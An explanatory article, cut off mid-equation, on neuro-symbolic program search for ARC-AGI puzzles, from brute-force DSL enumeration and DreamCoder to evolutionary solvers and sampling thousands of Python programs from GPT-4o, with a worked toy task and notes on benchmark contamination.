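# Language models as program samplers: neuro-symbolic search for abstract reasoning, and what it shows about scaling

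## Puzzles with a hidden rule and programs that state the rule

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program that meets a given specification. Since about 2023, researchers have combined it with large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. The language model writes many candidate programs, ordinary software runs each one against the specification, and the system uses the results to decide which ones to keep or repair. The model acts as a program sampler, drawing each candidate at random from its probability distribution over possible answers to the prompt. Researchers call these systems neuro-symbolic because they join a neural network to explicit symbolic machinery, here a code interpreter, though they disagree about how much of a system must be symbolic to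 qualify.

Most of the public evidence comes from one family of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet published in 2019. It is now called ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a nonprofit competition built on the puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams this month passed the 85% mark the organisers had set for beating the second version of the benchmark.

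### A small task, worked through

An ARC-AGI task consists of a few example pairs, in which a hidden rule turns each input grid into its output grid, and one or more test inputs. The solver has to work out the rule and produce every cell of the missing output grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that each task has at least two example pairs (the median is three), grids of at most 30 by 30 cells, and ten possible values per cell. People see these values as colours, but programs receive them as digits, which is why *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) recommends thinking of the benchmark as a programming test, even though it looks like a visual one.

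Here is an invented task, much smaller than a real one. A dot marks an empty cell, which a program reads as 0.

```
             input      output

example 1    4 . .      . . .
             . . .      . . .
             . . .      4 . .

example 2    . 2 .      . . .
             . . .      . . .
             . . 6      . 2 6

example 3    . . .      . . .
             7 . 3      . . .
             . . .      7 . 3

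test         5 . .        ?
             8 . 1
             . . .
```

Most people will see a rule quickly: coloured cells fall straight down until they hit the floor or another coloured cell. The same rule as a short Python function:

```python
def solve(grid):
    height = len(grid)
    new_columns = []
    for column in zip(*grid):                # each column, top to bottom
        coloured = [cell for cell in column if cell != 0]
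        blanks = [0] * (height - len(coloured))
        new_columns.append(blanks + coloured)     # blanks above, colours below
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*new_columns)]   # columns back to rows
```

On the test input, the function reads the first column as 5, 8, 0. It collects the two coloured cells, puts one blank above them and gets 0, 5, 8. The middle column stays empty, and the last column, 0, 1, 0, becomes 0, 0, 1. Put back into rows, the answer is:

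```
0 0 0
5 0 0
8 0 1
```

Finding that function from the three pairs is program synthesis, with the pairs as the specification. The verifier runs each candidate program on the three example inputs, compares the results with the known outputs, and rejects the candidate if even one cell is wrong. This check is mechanical and takes little compute. Knoop and Chollet think people work in a loosely similar way, seeing a couple of possible solutions and checking them in their heads.

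ARC researchers call it induction when a system writes the function first and then runs it on the test input. In transduction, the system looks at the three pairs and the test input and predicts the output grid directly, without stating a rule. A transductive answer to the task above would be just the nine digits. Transduction is simpler, but a predicted grid, unlike a function, can't be run on the examples. The review *ARC-AGI 2025* (2025) warns that the line between the two gets blurry. If a system adjusts a neural network's weights on the three pairs before predicting, the adjusted weights are arguably a program too, though one that nobody can read.

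### Why three examples leave many rules open

The first example alone fits many rules, such as turning the grid upside down or moving every cell down two rows. The second example eliminates both, since the 6 starts at the bottom and stays there. A solver might then suppose that cells in the top row move to the bottom row while all others stay put, but the third example eliminates that rule.

No number of examples can determine the test answer, though, if a rule can be any function from grids to grids. Three examples fix the rule's output for three inputs and no others. There are 10⁹ three-by-three grids with ten possible values per cell, and for each of them, some rule fits all the examples and gives that grid as the test answer. One such rule is a lookup table that stores the three example outputs and returns a blank grid for every other input.

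More plausible alternatives also pass the verifier. For example, the line `coloured = coloured[-1:]`, added to the function above just after it collects the coloured cells, keeps only the lowest one in each column. None of the examples has two coloured cells in the same column, so the altered function still reproduces all three outputs. On the test input, it deletes the 5 and leaves only the 8 in that column. The verifier cannot distinguish the two functions because they differ only on a kind of input missing from the examples.

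Choosing between rules that fit the examples therefore requires another criterion, and a classic one is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the shortest program. *ARC-AGI 2025* sketches a procedure that would probably solve the puzzles given enough computing power: list all programs in some general language in rough order of length, and take the first that reproduces every example pair. This gives the right result on the small task, because the deleting function needs an extra line and the lookup table has to spell out its stored grids. But the number of programs grows very quickly with length. Length also depends on the language. If a language had a single command for "keep only the lowest coloured cell", the deleting rule might be shorter than the falling one. So choosing a programming language means assuming that some rules are more likely than others, as does using the probabilities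 that a language model assigns to programs.

### Skill, and efficiency in acquiring skill

People prefer the falling rule for a different reason. They know that solid things pile up and do not vanish. The question of how much such knowledge a test should allow is central to the definition of intelligence that Chollet proposed with the benchmark in 2019. *ARC-AGI 2025* quotes this definition, in which a system's intelligence is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors (what it knows beforehand), its experience (the data it gets), and the difficulty of generalising (roughly, how far the new situations lie from that data).

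The definition separates skill from the ability to gain skill. A large enough lookup table can show any amount of skill at a task if someone has listed its situations in advance. Knoop and Chollet compare skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new ones as needed. In a single puzzle, the example pairs are the experience and the inferred rule is the skill, as *PotARCin* (2026) explains. *PotARCin* also asks whether a system that produces the right test output has a rule it could reuse on closely related inputs. The question makes sense because the deleting function would produce the right output for any test input without two coloured cells in a column.

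The definition also includes efficiency, which accuracy alone does not measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by more than a factor of 1,000. ARC Prize (2025) says that brute-force search could eventually solve every puzzle given unlimited time and resources, but that the organisers would not count this as intelligence. Since March 2025 they have reported the cost per task next to each score.

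The same definition explains why the puzzles require little prior knowledge. If they drew on history or vocabulary, a system with more training text would score higher without being any better at learning. Chollet and colleagues say that solvers need only "Core Knowledge", such as notions of objects, basic topology and elementary arithmetic, which children acquire before about the age of four. The public training tasks are partly meant to expose systems to all of these notions, so that they start with the same knowledge. In practice, this is hard to ensure when a language model has been trained on much of the internet.

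Someone who wants to know which jobs a system can do may care only about skill, and so need not accept the definition. Knoop and Chollet write that their opponents' belief that deep learning can scale all the way to AGI presupposes a definition of AGI in terms of skill.

### Versions, evaluation sets and attempts

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) both use the grid format. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces it with interactive games that have no stated rules. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page describes the first two versions as measuring passive fluid intelligence.

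| Set | Tasks in version 1 | Tasks in version 2 | Who can see the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | The organisers, plus companies whose models they test over the internet |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | The organisers only |

The version 2 figures come from ARC Prize's launch announcement. The organisers' later report, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), lists only the 400 training tasks carried over from version 1. The semi-private set was added in mid-2024, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page. The organisers needed it to test commercial models that run only on their makers' servers, and sending tasks to those servers carries some risk of a leak.

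*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for making a second version of the benchmark. Together, the entries to the 2020 competition had solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly with variations on brute-force program search. Version 1 also had a ceiling problem, since able people could solve over 97% of it without much effort.

Version 2 tasks combine more rules. Chollet and colleagues give "objects fall down" as an example of the kind of single rule that was often enough to solve a version 1 task, so the small task above would fit in version 1. A version 2 variant might have cells fall towards whichever edge has a grey marker, and change colour on landing according to a key in the corner of the grid. The marker would make the rule depend on context, and the key would define a symbol that means something only within that task.

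People can solve these tasks, but the description "easy for humans" needs qualifying. At least two testers from the general public solved each version 2 evaluation task, but testers failed on about a third of the test pairs they attempted, so a typical person would not solve the whole benchmark.

The number of guesses allowed per test input has also fallen, from three in the original specification to two on the current leaderboards, so an old three-guess score is slightly inflated compared with a new one. Under the rules on the ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, an entry submits exactly two grids per test input and gets the point if either matches in every cell. According to ARC Prize's launch announcement, some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need a second guess. On the small task, a careful solver would submit the stacked grid and the grid with the 5 deleted.

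Comparing a public score with a private one can mislead even more. In version 1, the public evaluation tasks were generally easier than the private ones because nobody had calibrated the two sets against each other. The public tasks and their answers are also available to anyone, so developers tune systems on them, and the training text of language models probably includes them.

In their 2024 leaderboard, the organisers published public and semi-private scores side by side and treated a gap of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting, meaning adaptation to particular tasks at the expense of the general skill. One entry scored 62.8% on the public set and 47.5% on the semi-private set, while another scored 42% and 43%. Because the gaps vary so much, no standard discount converts one kind of score into the other. Sampling noise adds uncertainty, since a score of 50% on 100 tasks has a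 standard error of five points.

To get a private score, entrants run their code offline on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, under a tight computing budget. In 2024 that budget was worth about $10 per entry, while the leaderboard for commercial models allowed up to $10,000. So the best private and semi-private scores usually come from different kinds of system with very different resources. The names are also confusing, because Kaggle's "public leaderboard" shows results on the semi-private set.

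Even the private set of version 1 leaked a little information, because four competitions reused the same 100 tasks and reported roughly 10,000 scores on them, each of which gave a small hint about the hidden tasks. For version 2, the organisers matched the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between them, and they withhold private results until a competition closes. They consider scores on the three sets directly comparable if the system has not overfitted.

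In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues describe how Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the organisers' prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The researchers infer that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data, enough to help on hidden tasks that resemble the public ones, though they cannot say how much it helped.

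### Two disputes about program samplers

Suppose a language model writes a thousand programs for the small task and forty pass the verifier, some stacking the cells and some deleting them. A further step picks a stacking program from the forty, and the system scores the point. The model's training may have made stacking programs more likely than deleting ones. One dispute is whether this whole process generalises, meaning that it acquires a new skill from three examples, or whether it retrieves an old skill and checks that it fits.

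The other dispute concerns the scaling-only view, which holds that more computing power, data and parameters in language models will be enough for general intelligence, without new kinds of architecture. Larger and better-trained models tend to write better programs, which supports this view. But the interpreter and the verifier are outside the model, and Knoop and Chollet argued in 2024 that scaling the existing approach would not be enough and that deep learning had to merge with program search. If a hybrid succeeds, both sides can cite it as evidence unless experiments separate the model's contribution from the search's.

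## Program search without a language model

Competitors were solving ARC tasks by trying every program, shortest first, well before language models were useful for them. Knoop and Chollet put GPT-3's score at 0%. Python is poorly suited to this search because most short Python programs have nothing to do with grids. So competitors wrote domain-specific languages (DSLs), small sets of hand-picked operations such as "rotate the grid" or "keep only the largest object", and searched over combinations of these operations.

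### Counting the candidates

Take a DSL with 100 operations, each of which turns one grid into another, and go back to the falling-cells task. Suppose that one operation, `transpose`, swaps rows and columns, and that another, `blanks_first`, moves the empty cells in each row to the left and keeps the coloured ones in order. The falling rule is then a program of three steps:

```
transpose  ->  blanks_first  ->  transpose
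```

The search tests each of the 100 one-step programs with the verifier. If none passes, it moves on to the 10,000 two-step programs, and then to the million three-step programs, which include the one above. It checks at most 1,010,100 candidates, which takes about a second at a million per second.

With b operations, there are about bⁿ programs of length n, a growth known as the combinatorial explosion. With 100 operations there are a trillion six-step programs, which would take nearly twelve days to try at a million programs per second. The seven-step programs would take about three years. Kaggle allows an entry 12 hours for 120 hidden tasks, or six minutes per task, which is enough time to try every four-step program but not every five-step one.

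Real DSLs are about this size. The ones in Ouellette (2024), *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI*, grew from 74 operations to 98. *ARC-AGI 2025* counts 160 in Michael Hodel's widely used ARC-DSL, which gives 17 trillion six-step programs. These program counts are rough, since many operations also take arguments or combine two grids.

Adding a "let cells fall" operation to the existing 100 would cut the small task from three steps to one, but it would also add about 6% to the number of six-step programs for every other task. Leaving an operation out can be worse, because search can't find a program that the language can't express. A DSL built by solving the public training tasks may not cover the hidden ones.

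Many candidate programs do the same thing, so a search can skip duplicates. Ouellette gives the example of three 90-degree turns, which equal one 270-degree turn. The seven rotations and reflections that change a square grid can be combined into 117,649 six-step programs, but these produce only eight different results. A search can store the grids that each partial program produces and drop any later partial program that produces the same grids, along with every longer program that begins with it. With 100 operations, dropping one two-step program removes 100 million six-step programs.

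The comparison has to include the test input, though. Otherwise, on the small task, the search would merge the stacking and deleting functions and might keep the wrong one.

### What brute force reached

A solver known as icecuber won the first Kaggle competition on ARC, in 2020. *ARC-AGI 2025* describes it as a fairly dumb brute-force search. It solved 19% of the hidden tasks, according to Knoop and Chollet, and refined versions of the approach had reached 36% by 2024. They say that brute force alone could solve at least 50%, which is consistent with the 49% that the 2020 entries solved collectively.

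Much of the effort went into making these solvers fast. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes them as trying chains of transformations, sometimes in heavily optimised low-level code, until one reproduced the examples. A fast unguided search can compete with one guided by a neural network, because running the network takes time that could be used to try more programs. According to the organisers' report on the 2024 competition, search guided by deep learning did not yet decisively beat brute force in a DSL. *ARC-AGI 2025* compares this with chess, where the leading program, Stockfish, had no neural network until 2020.

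Because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, faster code helps little. A machine 100 times as fast can search programs only one step longer in the same time. The extra rules in ARC-AGI-2 tasks also make the programs longer, and ARC Prize designed that version to be less susceptible to brute-force search.

### Growing the language and training a guide

The number of programs a search must consider is roughly its breadth (the number of likely operations at each step) raised to the power of its depth (the number of steps). *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) aims to reduce both. It shortens programs by learning new operations, and it narrows the choice at each step by training a neural network to predict which operations a task needs. It starts with a basic language and a set of training tasks, then repeats a cycle of three phases.

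1. **Wake.** The system tries to solve tasks by enumeration, but in order of the probability that the network gives each program, instead of by length. For a task x and a library of operations L, it looks for the program ρ with the highest P(x | ρ) · P(ρ | L). When a task consists of input-output examples, the first factor is 1 if the program reproduces them and 0 otherwise. The second is higher for programs that are short in the current language.
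2. **Abstraction.** The system rewrites the programs it has found in many equivalent forms, looks for fragments that recur, and adds a fragment to the library if this shortens the total description, meaning the library plus all the solutions written with it. A fragment that helps only one task usually costs more than it saves.
3. **Dreaming.** The network trains on solved tasks and on invented ones, in equal parts. To invent a task, the system draws a random program from the library and runs it to get outputs. It then searches for a solution, and the network learns to predict what the search found. Invented tasks matter because 100 to 200 real ones are too few to train a large network.

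The abstraction phase rewrites programs to find parts they share, even when those parts don't appear as repeated text. In one example, the system had solved "double each number in a list" and "subtract one from each number" with two clumsy recursive programs. Rewriting them exposed `map`, the standard operation that applies a function to every element of a list. There were about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs, too many to list, so Ellis and colleagues built a data structure that represents all of them with about a million nodes.

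Ellis and colleagues' most striking result is a program that sorts a list. The system first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest element, then the n-th largest, and finally sorted by taking the n-th largest for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the learned language the program has five function calls, and the search found it in under ten minutes. In the starting language the same program has 32 calls, and they estimate that brute force would need more than 10⁷² years to reach it.

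The researchers also tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems from a program synthesis competition, with ten minutes for each. It solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after. With the competition's own allowance of an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best competitor. It did this with a single learned library for all the problems, although the competition supplied hand-made operations for each one. When the researchers removed either the learned library or the network, DreamCoder solved fewer held-out problems.

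This kind of learning needs tasks of increasing difficulty, some of them easy enough to solve with the starting language and similar enough to share program fragments. List processing offers such tasks. ARC is a harder case because each task has its own rule, although the rules draw on common notions such as objects and symmetry. Efficient search also does not always solve many puzzles. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* presents a solver that uses neural "intuitions" to guide search in a DSL. The solver achieved a reported 235-fold improvement over brute force, but it solved only 3.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks.

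### Choosing each step after running the last one

DreamCoder's network takes a task as input, and its output guides the whole search. Ouellette's 2024 system, GridCoder, worked in much the same way. Its network took example pairs as input and assigned a probability to each operation at each position in the program, and the search then tested complete programs in order of their joint probability. GridCoder ran the network only a few times per task, which took little compute. But the probabilities for later operations did not account for what the earlier ones had done to the grid.

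Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, changed this with GridCoder 2. Its search tree begins with the input grids, and each branch adds one instruction. The search repeats these steps:

1. Run the instruction at the selected point in the tree and store the result.
2. If the result equals the target grids, stop, because the path to this point is a solution.
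3. Otherwise, give the network the target and all the intermediate results so far, and ask for every next instruction with a probability above 0.01.
4. Put the extended programs in a queue, ordered by joint probability, and take the most probable one next.

The method is execution-guided, since the network chooses each step in the light of what the previous steps produced.

To test whether such a system could combine familiar operations in unfamiliar ways, Ouellette used simple invented tasks, so that it was clear exactly what each system had seen in training. The 14 training tasks included flipping a grid, shifting it one column to the right, and shifting it and then flipping it. The seven test tasks used the same operations in new combinations, such as flipping the grid and then shifting it, or flipping it, shifting it and flipping it the other way. Each system had three minutes per test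 case.

The main competing method was test-time training, which Ouellette calls test-time fine-tuning. It adjusts a network's weights on a task's examples and then predicts the output grid without a program. Ouellette tested a competition entry of this type, which had come second in 2024, with and without two of its usual advantages. These were data augmentation, which makes extra training tasks by rotating and flipping existing ones, and the knowledge its small language model had gained from earlier training on text.

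| System | Unfamiliar test cases solved |
| --- | --- |
| GridCoder 2 | 80% |
| GridCoder 2's network without the search | 10% |
| GridCoder (2024) | 43% |
| Test-time training, network trained from scratch | 10% |
| The same, with augmentation | 36% |
| Pretrained network with augmentation, no test-time training | 50% |
| Pretrained network with augmentation and test-time training | 90% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because both systems use the same network and the same feedback from running each step. The system in the second row always takes the most probable instruction instead of searching. Search raised the score from 10% to 80%. So the network's first choice was usually wrong at some step, but the right program was still near enough to the top of the queue to find in three minutes.

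I would put less weight on the contrast between GridCoder 2's 80% and test-time training's 10%, because the two systems were given different information. GridCoder 2 had a DSL that could express every answer, and its training data included the correct program for each task, broken into steps. The other network was trained only on grids, though on four times as many. It is also hard to tell what caused the gain over the 2024 GridCoder, since that system had a different DSL as well as no feedback.

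In the last row, test-time training with all its usual advantages scored higher than GridCoder 2, which is awkward for program search. Ouellette attributes this to the tasks no longer being unfamiliar. Augmentation turned "shift right" into the test task "shift left", and the model's pretraining data probably included flips and shifts of tables. On this reading, test-time training mostly brings out knowledge that a network already has. That fits the scores, but the experiment can't show how the method would do on a task that was new to a pretrained network, because nobody can list everything in such a network's training data.

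Some of GridCoder 2's solutions were shorter than the programs Ouellette wrote. For a flip followed by a shift to the right, it left out the instruction that blanks the leftmost column, since that column was already blank in the given grid. Ouellette presents this as an efficient innovation. It is also a small case of the problem with the deleting function, because the shorter program would leave stray cells behind on a grid with colour in that column.

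GridCoder 2 is still very limited on real puzzles. Its DSL can't yet pick out objects, so at most 18 of the 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks can be solved with it. The system solved 83% of those, or 1.5% of the whole set.

### Evolving programs and scoring them by compression

Exact matching gives a search very little guidance, because a program that gets 80 of 81 cells right fails just like one that returns a blank grid. Evolutionary search uses a graded score instead. It keeps a population of candidate programs, ranks them by how close their outputs are to the targets, and makes new candidates by altering the better ones or combining parts of two.

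*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) presents FairlySymbolic, a solver with no neural network. Each candidate has a parser, which decides what counts as an object in the grid, a program of up to five rules that act on those objects, and a projector, which draws the result as a grid. All three evolve together, since moving a shape takes one rule if the parser treats it as a single object but may take several if the parser splits it up. The score compares the objects in the output and the target by number, colour, shape and position, then adds a smaller penalty for wrong cells.

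Given two minutes per task, Favole and colleagues' full system solved 184 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. It solved 153 when the score counted only exactly reproduced examples, and 107 when they replaced evolution with random candidates. So graded feedback helps, although random search in a well-chosen language solved more than half as many tasks as the full system.

With about an hour per task, FairlySymbolic solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in version 1 and 3 of the 120 in version 2. Lack of time doesn't seem to have limited it on version 2. With 64 minutes per task instead of 14, it found programs that fitted all the examples for 10 tasks instead of 7, but it still solved 3. Adding operations to its language raised the version 1 result from 73 tasks to 110, but the version 2 result stayed at 3.

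Favole and colleagues also counted how often a program that fits the examples gets the test right. Of the programs that fitted on the version 1 training tasks, 95% of those with one rule did so, against 47% of those with four or more. They are cautious about the cause, since harder tasks need longer programs. But a larger program space takes longer to search and also contains more wrong programs that fit the examples by accident and so pass the verifier.

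AlexNot, another evolutionary system without a neural network, did much better on version 2 (Case and Danger, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). It looks for the programs that best compress the data, and hand-written pattern-matchers for basic concepts guide the search.

Compression here means finding the shortest complete description of the outputs, counting both the program and corrections for whatever it gets wrong. In a language of 100 operations, naming one operation takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so the three-step falling program for the small task takes about 20 bits. Writing out the 27 output cells in full takes about 90 bits, so the lookup table scores worse. Correcting one wrong cell takes about 8 bits, 5 for its position and 3 for its value, so a two-step program with one wrong cell would take about 21 bits, slightly more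 than the correct program. The score is graded, like FairlySymbolic's, and favours short programs without a separate rule.

In practice, Case and Danger divide their objective into error and complexity, and they add preferences for simplicity drawn from language and perception because they do not think compression is enough. The compression idea is older than AlexNot. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* cites a 2021 solver by Sébastien Ferré that searched for the description that best compressed the grids.

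AlexNot scored 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, the equivalent of 16 tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. ARC Prize lists private scores of 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% for the top three entries of 2025, at about $0.20 per task. Case and Danger say that AlexNot is on a par with these at less than a 5,000th of the cost. I find the cost figure more believable than the parity, because people who write pattern-matchers by hand can read the public tasks, while the 2025 entrants could not read the private ones.

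AlexNot runs on all 240 semi-private and private tasks in under five minutes on the contest hardware, which leaves nearly the whole time budget for another solver. Case and Danger also combined it with NVARC, the purely neural system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, about seven points above NVARC's private score from the year before. The two scores come from different task sets, so the exact gain is uncertain, but a fast symbolic search does seem to solve some tasks that a strong neural solver misses.

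AlexNot is still far from the best results of 2026. On the same leaderboard, Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) reports 87.22% for a system in which a language model writes and tests the programs, and Faisal gives the winning private score as 91.25%. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept for making hybrid systems more symbolic, and they do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

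### Chollet's case for joining the two

In the 2024 talk with Knoop, Chollet gave a general reason to expect hybrids to win. He described abstraction as comparing things and dropping the details that don't matter, and said there are exactly two ways to do it. Value-centric abstraction merges things that are close by a continuous measure of distance, as when someone recognises a face. Program-centric abstraction merges discrete things whose structure matches exactly, as when a programmer notices that two functions are the same apart from one argument. Chollet argued that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are very good at the first and badly suited to the second.

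Deep learning and program search have opposite weaknesses. A network makes fast, approximate judgements but needs a great deal of data. Discrete search can find an exact rule from three examples, but the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with program length. Chollet proposed using the network's judgements to decide where to search. He compared this to chess, where players use intuition to choose a few lines of play and then calculate those in detail.

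If a guide narrows 100 operations to 5 at each step, the number of six-step programs falls from a trillion to 15,625. But if the guide has an independent 90% chance of keeping the right operation at each step, it keeps the right program only 53% of the time. This is a reason to order the candidates by probability, as GridCoder 2 does, and to discard only the very unlikely ones.

For ARC, Chollet suggested that a network could learn a map of grids or a map of programs. On a map of grids, a line from the input to the output would pass near the intermediate grids and so suggest the steps between them. Ouellette's 2024 experiments tried something close to both. For the map of grids, Ouellette trained a network to estimate how many operations separate two grids, and at each step the search took the operation whose result seemed closest to the target. This did worse on ARC tasks than predicting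 the program directly. The training distances were often too long, because random sequences of operations contain detours like the three 90-degree turns. The distance between two grids also depends on the DSL, so a map of grids has to be learned again whenever the DSL changes.

Chollet's mathematical claim is that the number of possible programs explodes with length, which any system that searches for long programs has to deal with somehow. His empirical claim, that transformers can't do exact, discrete reasoning on their own, was based on the models of 2024, so later models could overturn it without affecting the case for guided search. The argument also leaves open how much prior knowledge the guide needs. Ouellette's network learned from 14 kinds of task, and DreamCoder's learned from a few hundred at most, plus the ones it invented. A large language model is trained on a great deal of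 human-written code, and by late 2024 the top ARC entries were already combining such models with search.

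## Drawing thousands of candidate programs from a language model

A language model makes it practical to search for programs in Python, which is too general for enumeration. The model gives most of its probability to programs that a person might write, and a prompt containing the task shifts that probability towards programs that might solve it. Nobody has to design a DSL or train a model on puzzles to guide the search, but each candidate takes far more computing power than one in an enumerative search.

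The best-known early example is an experiment on ARC-AGI-1 that Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran in June 2024. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Greenblatt describes drawing about 8,000 Python programs per task from OpenAI's GPT-4o and solving 50% of 100 randomly chosen public evaluation tasks. With a simple prompt alone, GPT-4o solved 9% of the public set. Greenblatt soon had to qualify the title's claim that his result was state of the art (SoTA).

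### AlphaCode and Hypothesis Search

Greenblatt compared the method to AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes sampling up to a million programs per problem. To vary the samples, the researchers generated half in Python and half in C++, and put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt. They then ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement. About 99% failed, but thousands could still remain, and the rules allowed only ten submissions.

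To choose among the remaining programs, the researchers trained another model to write extra test inputs, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on them, and submitted one program from each of the largest groups. This worked best, perhaps because correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in many different ways. AlphaCode's average rank in ten contests was within the top 54.3% of human participants.

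*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to ARC with GPT-4, GPT-4o's predecessor. For each task, GPT-4 wrote 64 possible rules in English, condensed them to eight, and wrote eight Python programs for each of these. Wang and colleagues ran the programs on the example pairs and gave GPT-4 up to three rounds to repair those that failed.

In 2023, this method solved 30% of a set of 100 public training tasks, with one guess per test input. GPT-4 solved 17% when it predicted the output grid directly, and 23% when it wrote 64 programs without first stating rules in English. Icecuber's solver, which enumerates programs in a good DSL and uses no language model, solved 43% of the same tasks.

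### How Greenblatt's system handled a task

GPT-4o accepts images, so the prompt included a picture of each grid. Greenblatt did not rely on the pictures, because GPT-4o read them badly. The prompt also described the grids as text in several ways, using spreadsheet-style names for the cells. For the second example of the falling-cells task, a simplified version would look like this:

```
grid           A  B  C
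           1   0  2  0
           2   0  0  0
           3   0  0  6

shapes     2: B1          6: C3
changes    2 to 0: B1     0 to 2: B3
```

The "shapes" line lists the connected groups of cells of each colour. Greenblatt also listed each shape as if it sat in the top left corner, so that two copies of a shape in different places had the same description. The "changes" line compares input and output. Here it shows that the 2 disappears from B1 and appears in B3, while the 6 stays in the same cell. This comparison works only if the two grids have the same size, so Greenblatt wrote separate prompts for tasks where the size changes.

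Each prompt was few-shot, meaning that it contained several solved examples. Greenblatt wrote the step-by-step reasoning for these by hand, and GPT-4o had to follow the same order, reasoning first about the rule and then about how to code it before writing the code. With images, a prompt was around 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

GPT-4o then wrote 5,120 programs per task across four versions of the prompt. Greenblatt ran them all on the example pairs. If fewer than 32 reproduced every example, the system began a round of revision.

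It ranked the failed programs by how many output cells they got wrong and picked 12 near misses, with a small penalty for programs too similar to those already picked. GPT-4o received each program's actual output next to the correct one and wrote about 3,000 revised programs in total. On the small task, one near miss might be a program that moves the whole grid down two rows. It gets 24 of the 27 output cells right, but it pushes the 6 in the second example and the 7 and 3 in the third off the bottom edge. Listing those three missing cells gives GPT-4o a strong hint about what to fix.

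Finally, the system took every program that reproduced the examples, ran it on the test input, and submitted the three most common output grids. If these programs produced fewer than three different grids, the system also counted outputs from programs that nearly reproduced the examples, giving more weight to the closer ones. It rejected any answer identical to the test input, since no ARC task has such an answer and programs that change nothing often get most cells right.

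### What each part contributed

Greenblatt reported accuracy on the same 100 tasks for several stages of the system.

| Setup | Programs per task | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text grids, one prompt for all tasks | 1,024 | 25% |
| Separate prompts by grid size, spreadsheet notation | 1,024 | 27% |
| A variant of that prompt | 1,024 | 28% |
| The list of changed cells added | 1,024 | 30% |
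| The same prompt, more samples | 2,048 | 34% |
| All four prompts pooled | 5,120 | 37% |
| Pooled, plus one round of revision | 8,160 | 50% |

With 100 tasks, one point is a single task, so each small difference between prompts means little on its own. Pooling prompts for variety gave no measurable gain, since Greenblatt estimated that 4,096 programs from the best prompt alone would also have reached 37%.

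Revision had a large effect, adding 13 points with fewer samples than the first stage. Greenblatt was surprised by how much it helped. It solved about a fifth of the still-unsolved tasks in both the evaluation set and the easier training set. Later systems run many rounds of revision.

The project took about six days of work and roughly $40,000 in GPT-4o fees, most of it spent during development. Greenblatt estimated that the system used over 1,000 times as much computing power per task as earlier ARC solvers.

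### The test on hidden tasks and the correction

GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included the public evaluation tasks, so the organisers' run of Greenblatt's method on the new semi-private set was an important check for memorisation. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the method scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one. Icecuber's solver fell from 39% to 17% between the same two sets. If GPT-4o had mostly been recalling answers, Greenblatt's score should have fallen too.

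Greenblatt originally claimed a new state of the art by comparing his method's 50% on the public set with a previous record of 34% on the private set. A reader pointed out that the earlier solver had scored 52% on the public set, the only set both had attempted, so the new method was no better there. Greenblatt endorsed the comment, changed the post to say that the 34% came from "a similarly difficult dataset", and wrote that he would not have claimed the record had he known.

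The semi-private result restored part of the claim, because 43% was the highest score on ARC Prize's new leaderboard, but the leaderboard did not include the earlier solver that scored 52% and 34%. That solver had also worked within the contest's tight computing limits, which Greenblatt did not face.

### Why accuracy grows with the logarithm of the sample count

Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of samples added about three percentage points to accuracy. This logarithmic growth looks odd at first, because repeated sampling raises the chance of solving any single task much faster.

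Let p be the probability that a single sample solves a given task. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

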